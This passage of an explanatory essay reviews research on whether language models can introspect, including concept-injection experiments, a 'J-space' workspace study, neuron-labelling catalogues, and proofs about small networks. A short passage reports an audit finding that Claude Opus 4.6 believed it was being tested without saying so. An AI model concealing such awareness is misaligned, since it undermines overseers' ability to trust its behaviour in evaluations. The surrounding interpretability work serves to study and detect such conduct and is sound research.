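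In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey got around this problem by altering a model's activations and then asking whether it noticed anything. Lindsey knew what each alteration was, so he could check the model's answers. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the method to neurosurgery.

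### Planting a concept

To find the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply began. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". This removes what the requests have in common and leaves a list of numbers specific to dust. If a layer had only two units, with activations of 5 and 2 for dust and averages of 4 and 2, the pattern would be (1, 0). Injecting it at strength 2 would add 2 to the first activation and nothing to the second.

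The experimenters told the model in a prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations on some trials and not on others. They then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

An injected pattern also makes the model more likely to write about the concept. A model could therefore write the word, notice that it doesn't fit, and infer that the concept had been injected. In one trial the model began by denying any injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey counted a report as a success only if the model first said it had noticed a thought, then named the right concept, and wrote coherently.

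The yes-or-no question guards against another shortcut. A model asked "What are you thinking about?" might answer "dust" simply because the injection makes that word more likely. To answer "yes", the model has to turn the injection into a word unrelated to dust.

### What Claude detected

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent.

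The model detected abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal" most easily. Random patterns were much harder to detect, and the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials even at four times the strength used for words. This suggests it was not simply responding to any disturbance of a certain size.

On most trials the model did not detect the injected concept, even when the injection clearly affected its reply. For example, when "ocean" was injected, it once denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, it wrote about the concept instead of answering the question.

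Successful reports also contain details that nobody can check. For example, a model may describe a thought as unusually intense, but the experiment confirms only that the model noticed something and named the right concept. Lindsey suspects that the models make up some of the other details.

Another experiment tested whether a model consults its earlier state without being asked to introspect. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, as though Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude apparently compared the word with a record of what it had been about to write, and altering that record changed its answer. A system can therefore sincerely misreport its own past when its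 record is wrong.

### Information that is missing from the answer

A language model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and reuses them when processing later tokens. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The text of the first exchange was fixed in advance and contained no clue, so the injection could affect the answer only through the stored results.

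The injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Someone who saw only the model's answers would conclude that it had not detected the injection.

The inner layers gave a different result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which word each layer makes most likely. From about layer 48, an injection made "yes" more likely. The probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

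The team also added a document to the prompt. It explained how a model's earlier internal states can influence its later computation and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of the model answering yes was 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one. The document raised false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

The document contained nothing about whether a concept had been injected on a given trial, so it can only have changed how the model used information already in its activations. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have been in a similar position, if their brains registered where the stockings lay but did not use this information when answering questions. In a language model, researchers can check for such unused information by examining the activations.

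Irrelevant or false information can also help. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, the model reached 84 percent accuracy with a page of meaningless filler text. It did about as well when they told it, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights. In Llama-3.3-70B, the accurate document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The document begins by contradicting the claim that models can't introspect, so it may work mainly by making them less inclined to deny that they can.

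*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others, looked for the source of that habit. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise it, the study found "gate" features in Gemma-3-27B that make the model answer no by default. After an injection, features in earlier layers suppress the gates. Removing directions associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent. The ability was absent before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

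| Model and condition | Says yes without an injection | Says yes after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best layer and strength | 0% | about 20%, and names the concept |
| Qwen 32B, no document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 32B, accurate document | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B, unaltered | 0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, refusal directions removed | 7.3% | 63.8% |

### Two conditions for introspection

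Whether these results count as introspection depends on the definition. Like Belinda Li, Lindsey requires a model's description of itself to be accurate and to depend causally on what it describes. Lindsey also requires that the state affect the answer internally rather than through the model's own text, and that the model represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

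The first of Singh and colleagues' two conditions is privileged access, by which they mean that nobody could get the answer from the input alone. They take this condition from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues. Song and colleagues, like Belinda Li, require a system to do better than an outsider with no more computing power.

The second condition is second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. Classifying a film review as positive uses a model's internal representation of the review, but that isn't introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activations exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything as a state of the system, so accuracy alone can't show that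 a model meets the second condition.

They applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues took sentences describing everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her, and divided them into two groups according to a model's activations. They then showed the model examples labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

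Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did just as well using only the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them. They then repeated the test with groups that still depended on the model's activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

In a related experiment, models predicted how strongly they would hold on to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama-3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46 percent of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as France and Rome, scored 50 percent. Neither of these tests shows privileged access.

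### Injection or just something odd

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, since the input is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that a model could answer yes because its state is unusual in some general way. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are always true together.

To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

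Another possibility is that an injection makes a model less sure of its answer to any question, so a model that normally says no would say yes more often. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that answers to such questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points.

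These controls are weaker than they look. Going from 0.8 to 39.9 percent multiplies the odds of a yes by about 82. If a question such as whether people can breathe underwater starts with a yes probability of 0.001 percent, the same multiplication raises it to only about 0.08 percent, which would look like no effect. Questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, in some conditions more than the question about injections.

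*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and reruns existing experiments on a wide range of models. It examines whether models answer incorrectly because they have learned to present themselves as AI systems without mental states, and tests how much of the effect can be explained without introspection.

Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent self-knowledge, which generally weakens the case for introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller argues that those developers now have to show their models are different.

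That argument assumes that training is not especially likely to produce introspection. Someone who expects training to produce it would need less evidence. The open models' results make an ordinary explanation of Claude's reports more plausible but don't establish one, because nobody has shown that Claude produces its reports the way the open models do.

### The case for a limited ability

The best reply to these objections is that models can identify the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They stopped the injection before asking and shuffled the list between repetitions, so neither a general tendency to say yes nor a tendency to write the concept's name could produce the right number. In the best condition, the inner layers favoured the right answer almost every time for programming and 89 percent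 of the time for death, but never for cats or bread.

Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The inner layers' answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected. With the accurate document and a correct description of the injection, they carried 1.05 bits, up from 0.61 without the document.

Lederman and Mahowald object that readings of this kind show only that the effects of an injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree. A model could choose "death" because that concept is still active, without representing the concept as part of its own state. The evidence supports a causal link between a particular internal change and a particular report, but does not show whether the model meets the second-order condition.

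Singh and colleagues' three-way test doesn't rule out introspection either. A person may notice that they are suddenly preoccupied with bread without knowing whether an advertisement or brain stimulation caused it. Singh and colleagues grant that a system that really monitors its own states could fail to identify their source. They conclude that the existing tests don't establish introspection, not that the models lack it. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

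Newer studies look directly for the mechanism behind these reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) alters a model's hidden activations at one of several positions in a text, without changing the text itself, and asks the model which position was altered, if any. It identifies one set of components that affects whether the model reports a change and another that affects which position it reports. A general bias towards answering yes can't explain why a model names the correct position, although a component could still respond to an anomaly there without representing it as the model's own state.

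Training can make detection of injected concepts much more reliable. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model to detect these concepts with 100 percent accuracy and identify them with 84 percent. But training it only to detect concepts did little to help it identify them, and neither kind of training did much to help it control them. The model seems to have learned particular tasks rather than a general ability to inspect itself.

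### A small reportable part of the model

Injected concepts are artificial, so the experiments don't show which parts of its ordinary processing a model can report. A July 2026 Anthropic study by Gurnee, Lindsey and others, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, addressed this question. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. The theory holds that people are conscious of whatever enters the workspace.

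The study looked for internal patterns that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it actually says it. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. For a layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in layer ℓ),

with the average taken over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

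For example, suppose raising one activation by 1 raises the score for "bread" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another. The average effect is 2, so an activation of 4 adds 8 to the score. The average matters because an activation might lead to the word in one sentence by accident. A high average means the activation generally prepares the model to say the word.

When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the model only counted. But the lens's highest-scoring words in the middle layers included "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. In other cases, the lens showed words for a bug in code and for suspicious search results before the model had written anything about them.

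The researchers call the set of these patterns the J-space. Only a few of its words are strongly active at a time, and most features the model represents lie outside it. The share inside it can't be measured exactly because each layer has more word patterns than dimensions, so the same activations can be split into them in many ways. The researchers have to limit how many words count at once, and they describe that limit as somewhat arbitrary. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word.

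With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. The patterns that prepare a model to report something therefore also contribute to its reasoning, so a report based on them can reflect a real cause of its behaviour.

A training experiment supports this. The team trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing the patterns for these words largely reversed the improvement.

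### What reviewers made of the workspace

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache are two of the neuroscientists behind the brain theory. They had discussed the J-space work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions. On their theory, a conscious machine would need a workspace with global availability and self-monitoring. Global availability lets the machine select information and use it flexibly. Self-monitoring, as they define it, means that the machine gathers information about itself and uses it in its reasoning.

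The Anthropic study gives clearer evidence for the first property. A word in the J-space about a bug represents the code, not the model, even if the model can report the word. The best evidence for self-monitoring comes from a model told not to think about something. When it failed, "damn" appeared in its J-space. This looks like a reaction to the model's own state, though one word doesn't show what the reaction was about.

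The study's search also began with patterns that a model is ready to put into words, so the model's ability to report them is expected. Their role in reasoning is the more important finding because the search did not select for it.

Public reactions mostly concerned consciousness. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) notes that supporters and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious, when it claimed only an analogy with one theory of conscious thought. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) points out that the company has not shown that Claude feels anything. *J-Space* (2026) questions how much of the research is new, since Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning and the planning of rhymes in an earlier model.

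The study acknowledges that information in a human workspace circulates through loops, whereas within one pass through a language model it moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The lens mainly covers concepts that fit into a single token, so it misses part of whatever workspace the model has.

### How many bits a report contains

Self-reports of this kind need little capacity. Suppose half of Lindsey's trials have an injection, with each of 50 words equally likely. Each word has a 1 in 100 chance of being the right answer, so a correct report supplies log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Because Opus misses about 80 percent of injections, the average over all trials is about 0.67 bits.

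A model's full internal state is far larger than a report of a few bits. Llama-3.1-8B passes 4,096 numbers between layers for each token. At 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits per layer, or about 2.1 million bits across all its layers. The counting proof rules out only a complete record, so it does not rule out such a short report.

A workspace holds more information than a single report but far less than the model's full internal state. If 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 are active at once, listing them takes about 271 bits. That is about 0.4 percent of the bits needed to store the 4,096 activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits each. The list might include "bread" and "halfway", but it could not reproduce those activations. A workspace selects a few concepts as the model runs, whereas the trained explainers need someone to supply each feature.

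To detect abnormal activations, a model also needs a baseline for normal ones. Lindsey points out that a single layer could detect departures from a fixed baseline with one neuron per monitored direction. Monitoring 50 directions would take only 50 neurons. But normal activations depend on the prompt, so the model also has to compute the baseline for each new context. No one injected concepts into these models during training, so any such detector must have developed for another purpose, and it may detect only the kinds of change relevant to that purpose.

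## Written catalogues of a network's parts

The counting proof does not limit the length of a description stored on disk, because such a description does not have to come from the units that produce the model's activations, as the model's own report on them does. Researchers have built external records of this kind for language models, cataloguing a model's parts one at a time.

### OpenAI's 2023 catalogue

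An early catalogue came from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the three steps:

- Explain. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and picked the 20 that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 read these passages along with the activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
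- Simulate. GPT-4 then read other passages and used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token.
- Score. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, so a perfect explanation would get 1.

A stricter test replaces a neuron's real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. For comparison, the team also replaced the activations with their average. If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. This test takes a lot of computing, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

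Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting" and acknowledged that the vast majority of all the explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

The team then searched for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. It had GPT-4 explain a random direction, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The higher scores don't show that the model uses these directions, because the team selected them for being easy to explain.

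An explanation could score highly and still contain mistakes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL's neurons fired on all the text that fitted GPT-4's explanations and on no other text. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 gave the highest confidence had high error rates. Many of the best-scoring ones were also extremely vague, and the paper suggested that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

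### Newer catalogues

Later catalogues cover larger models and often describe features instead of neurons. To make one, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, collect text that activates each feature, and have a language model label the feature. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), one published set of autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models has tens of millions of features. Autoencoders for the largest Llama models could have billions.

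The labels vary in quality. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, labelled one feature of Llama-3.1-8B on Neuronpedia "phrases related to automation and automatic processes". A feature of Gemma 3 on the same site has the label "ACLs, lumps, salt, bitrate" and no score.

Scoring by correlation can also reward labels that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 1,000 tokens of text include "stop" 20 times, ten of them after one of those words. The label "the word stop" is wrong in half of these cases, yet its predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the feature. If the test passages come from text that strongly activates the feature, they will contain few other uses of "stop", and the score will be even higher.

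Newer methods test and revise their explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to sort a neuron's activations into separate meanings, explain each meaning and correct the explanations against the neuron's real activity. Its explanations predict activations better than those written in a single attempt. Tigges and colleagues also tested their agents with input synthesis, which checks whether someone can use a description to write new text that activates the neuron.

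Another option is to write entries only when someone needs them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. They rewarded the pair for accurate rebuilding. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training does not directly reward readable or truthful text, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

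As of November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

### What the labels leave out

Most labels describe what activates a part and omit what the part does next. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the neuron prepares the model to start the next word with a capital letter or helps count sentences.

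*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its descriptions scored as well as a human expert's on automated measures. The description that left out "John" in Shone and Dunlap's example came from this catalogue.

A list of features can also miss part of what a layer represents. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measured this for a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features for many layers. The paper tested how well a small story-writing model still predicted text when its activations were rebuilt from 1,536 features. On a scale where 1 means the rebuilt activations work as well as the originals and 0 means they work no better than zeros, the average score was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. A longer list might do better, but even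 perfect labels for this one would explain little of what happens in the last layer.

### Labels and interactions

The published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B have 131,072 features in each of 32 layers, or about 4.2 million. A label like the one about automation is about nine tokens, or roughly 100 bits at 11 bits per token. The table compares a full set of such labels with lists of the features' interactions. The last column assumes the model can store 16 billion bits, or 2 per weight.

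| Contents of the list | Entries | Bits per entry | Total, in billions of bits | Compared with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label for every feature | 4.2 million | 100 | 0.42 | 2.6% |
| Ten links from each feature to the next layer | 41 million | 17 | 0.69 | 4.3% |
| Yes or no for every pair in adjacent layers | 533 billion | 1 | 533 | 33 times |
| Yes or no for every pair in different layers | 8.5 trillion | 1 | 8,521 | 533 times |

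The labels would fit inside the model, but a record of whether each pair of features in adjacent layers interacts would not. The last row matters because the residual stream carries features past the next layer, so a feature in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 20. That row still omits how strong each interaction is and whether it depends on a third feature.

The third row's 533 billion bits are more than four times the 128 billion needed to list the model's weights at 16 bits each. But the weights and the features' directions, which together take up only about 400 billion bits, determine which features can affect each other. The table of pairs is therefore highly redundant, and someone could recalculate any entry when needed instead of storing it.

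If most pairs don't interact, the list can be much shorter. Naming one feature in the next layer takes log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits, so ten links per feature need little more space than the labels. If the model stored only labels and links, it could hold up to about 225 links per feature. Nobody knows how many links a faithful description of Llama-3.1-8B would need.

The tables are easy to store outside the model. The table for adjacent layers takes up 67 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, and the table for all layers takes up about a terabyte.

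### Using the record

Someone still has to read the catalogue, and reading 4.2 million labels at three seconds each would take about 87 weeks of full-time work. Checking 533 billion pairs at one per second would take 17,000 years. A language model reads faster, but one that can take in a million tokens at once would need about 38 batches for the labels alone.

Reading in batches makes it hard to combine entries. If a behaviour depends on features in the first, twentieth and last batches, the reader has to remember the earlier two features until reaching the last. Notes help only if the reader already knows which details will matter. A system that consults a record of itself has the same difficulty, because each entry has to pass through the system's limited working memory.

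An index can narrow the search. A reader can find the feature labelled "automation" in seconds, but few useful searches will turn up the one labelled "ACLs, lumps, salt, bitrate". Searching for words also doesn't identify the parts that caused a particular answer, and those parts may have labels unrelated to the answer's subject. Further training may make the entries out of date.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

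Finding the parts behind a behaviour is difficult even with full access to the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the time this takes grows with network size in ordinary layered networks, which also form part of every standard language model.

In one circuit-finding problem, the investigator has a network, an input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are switched off. The investigator can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but finding one is much harder. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 8 million years.

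Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, would provide a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may then require searching all the inputs.

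| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find neurons that respond to every input in one group and none in another | Fast |
| Find a circuit that works for one input, and one neuron it cannot do without | Fast |
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that works for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that works for every input | Harder than NP-complete, as far as anyone knows |

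The first task resembles labelling. An investigator can run the inputs once and check each neuron separately, so doubling the number of neurons only doubles the number of checks. Labels therefore require less computing time and storage than interactions.

The second task is easy because it doesn't require a small circuit. Suppose an investigator puts a million neurons in some order and switches off more and more of them, starting from the front. The output is right with none switched off and wrong with all switched off, so at some point switching off one more neuron must make it wrong. The investigator can find such a point in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons still on just before that point form a working circuit, but hundreds of thousands of them may be unnecessary.

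The difficulty remains even in networks with few layers. Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't remove it either, because Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding one. They also found an easier version of a related problem, in which one checks whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group. A group of 20 neurons has only about a million combinations to test, however large the rest of the network is.

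These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to search than the hardest networks of the same size. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Methods without guarantees can still find useful circuits. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model made its verbs agree with their subjects, which is a small enough group to study even if a smaller circuit exists.

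An outside investigator with unlimited storage faces the same search as a network studying itself, because the difficulty comes from the number of combinations.

### Trading precision for length

An investigator can avoid some of this work by accepting a less precise answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much precision is lost. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they gave the right answer for 99.92 percent of inputs.

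The networks all work in much the same way. They give each number attention that grows about 3.4-fold whenever the number increases by 1, then copy the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive. If the inputs are 5, 9, 12 and 20, the network gives 20 about 20,000 times as much attention as 12, so it outputs 20.

The team used this explanation to prove that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. A proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The team devised 102 proof strategies, and the table shows five of them.

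| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on leftover errors | 2²¹, or 2 million | 0.0003% |

Trying all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs requires no understanding of the network. The cubic proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the largest number might be 20. Because attention mixes contributions in proportion, if neither 5 nor 9 can push the answer away from 20 when it is the only other number, a mixture of the two can't either. The proof is about 4 million times shorter than trying every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 percentage points lower.

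The sub-cubic proofs also avoid checking every set of three numbers by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming that the network always receives the most damaging one. Some also replace a table of attention values with a simpler one in which only the size of each number matters. The simpler table is nearly correct because the main pattern in the original is about 620 times as strong as the next.

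The averaging step shows how understanding can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose an output is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 in one case and 0 and 10 in another. The sum is always 10, but taking the worst value of each part separately gives a minimum of 0 + 0 = 0. An investigator who knows that the second part depends mainly on which case applies can add its average for each case to the first part. The minimum is then 10, which is correct. In the networks, this step doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

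Gross and colleagues also counted how many values each explanation leaves to be measured. This number falls from about 2³⁰ when trying every input to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹³ for the sub-cubic one. Among proofs of equal length, those using the simplified attention table proved higher accuracy for networks that the table matched more closely. A better understanding of the network can therefore shorten a proof, but any mistakes or omissions in that understanding lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

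The same method can compare rival explanations. Researchers had given different explanations of networks that learned certain algebraic operations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned these explanations into proofs of the networks' accuracy. Its own, more complete explanation gave shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy.

Proofs about large models are much harder, because a proof must allow for small unexplained errors combining in the worst possible way. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can double any error from the layer before. After ten layers the error bound is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

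*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tried to automate these proofs by building them from a list of features. The proof treats each neuron as though only its strongest feature affected it and counts the other features as error. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30 percent of the total input from features, and the proofs could guarantee nothing useful about the whole model. The researchers then trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. This raised the share to 60 percent, and the crosscoders still rebuilt the activations almost as accurately, but higher shares reduced accuracy. A catalogue's designers can therefore choose features that interact less, but only to a limited extent before accuracy falls.

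Narrower claims are easier to prove. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about a model's attention that hold for one input and a limited range of small changes to it.

Some researchers have also turned from complete descriptions to more specific questions. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards work such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

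### Whether larger systems need more capable explainers

Pugh's saying implies that a more complex brain would need a cleverer mind to understand it. In an online discussion of the saying, one participant replied that an explainer must be capable enough to write useful explanations, but saw no obvious reason for this threshold to rise with the size of the system. Another thought it might or might not rise, possibly depending on whether the builders had tried to make the system easy to interpret.

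In the 2023 catalogue, scores fell sharply when OpenAI explained larger models with the same method, while more capable explainers improved them only slowly. This seemed to support Pugh, but the models' size may not have caused the drop. OpenAI could raise the scores by training models with a different activation function, and Cammarata made InceptionV1 easier to interpret without changing its size. Cammarata, whose idea had started the 2023 project, now reports that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

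Newer explainers are also often no larger than the models they describe. Choi and colleagues used an explainer with 8 billion weights for a model of the same size, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with copies of the model under study. Li and colleagues' 70-billion-weight explainer was no better at explaining Llama-3.1-8B than Llama-3.1-8B itself was.

A large model may still have parts that a weaker explainer can't describe. OpenAI noted that a neuron might represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. More capable models probably have more such concepts, so the threshold could depend on what a model knows rather than on how many parts it has. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) argues that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the data. A copy of the model has an advantage as the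 explainer because it has learned the same concepts, but it may not be able to put them into words.

The participant who doubted Pugh is probably right about single parts. A model with ten times as many neurons takes about ten times as much labelling, and the same explainer can do most of it. But an explainer that can handle one neuron at a time needs some way to group neurons before it can explain how they work together to predict a token, and finding good groups may well require more ability as the model grows. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest to predict a token with similar fidelity, and the number of possible pairs among them is about 400 times as large.
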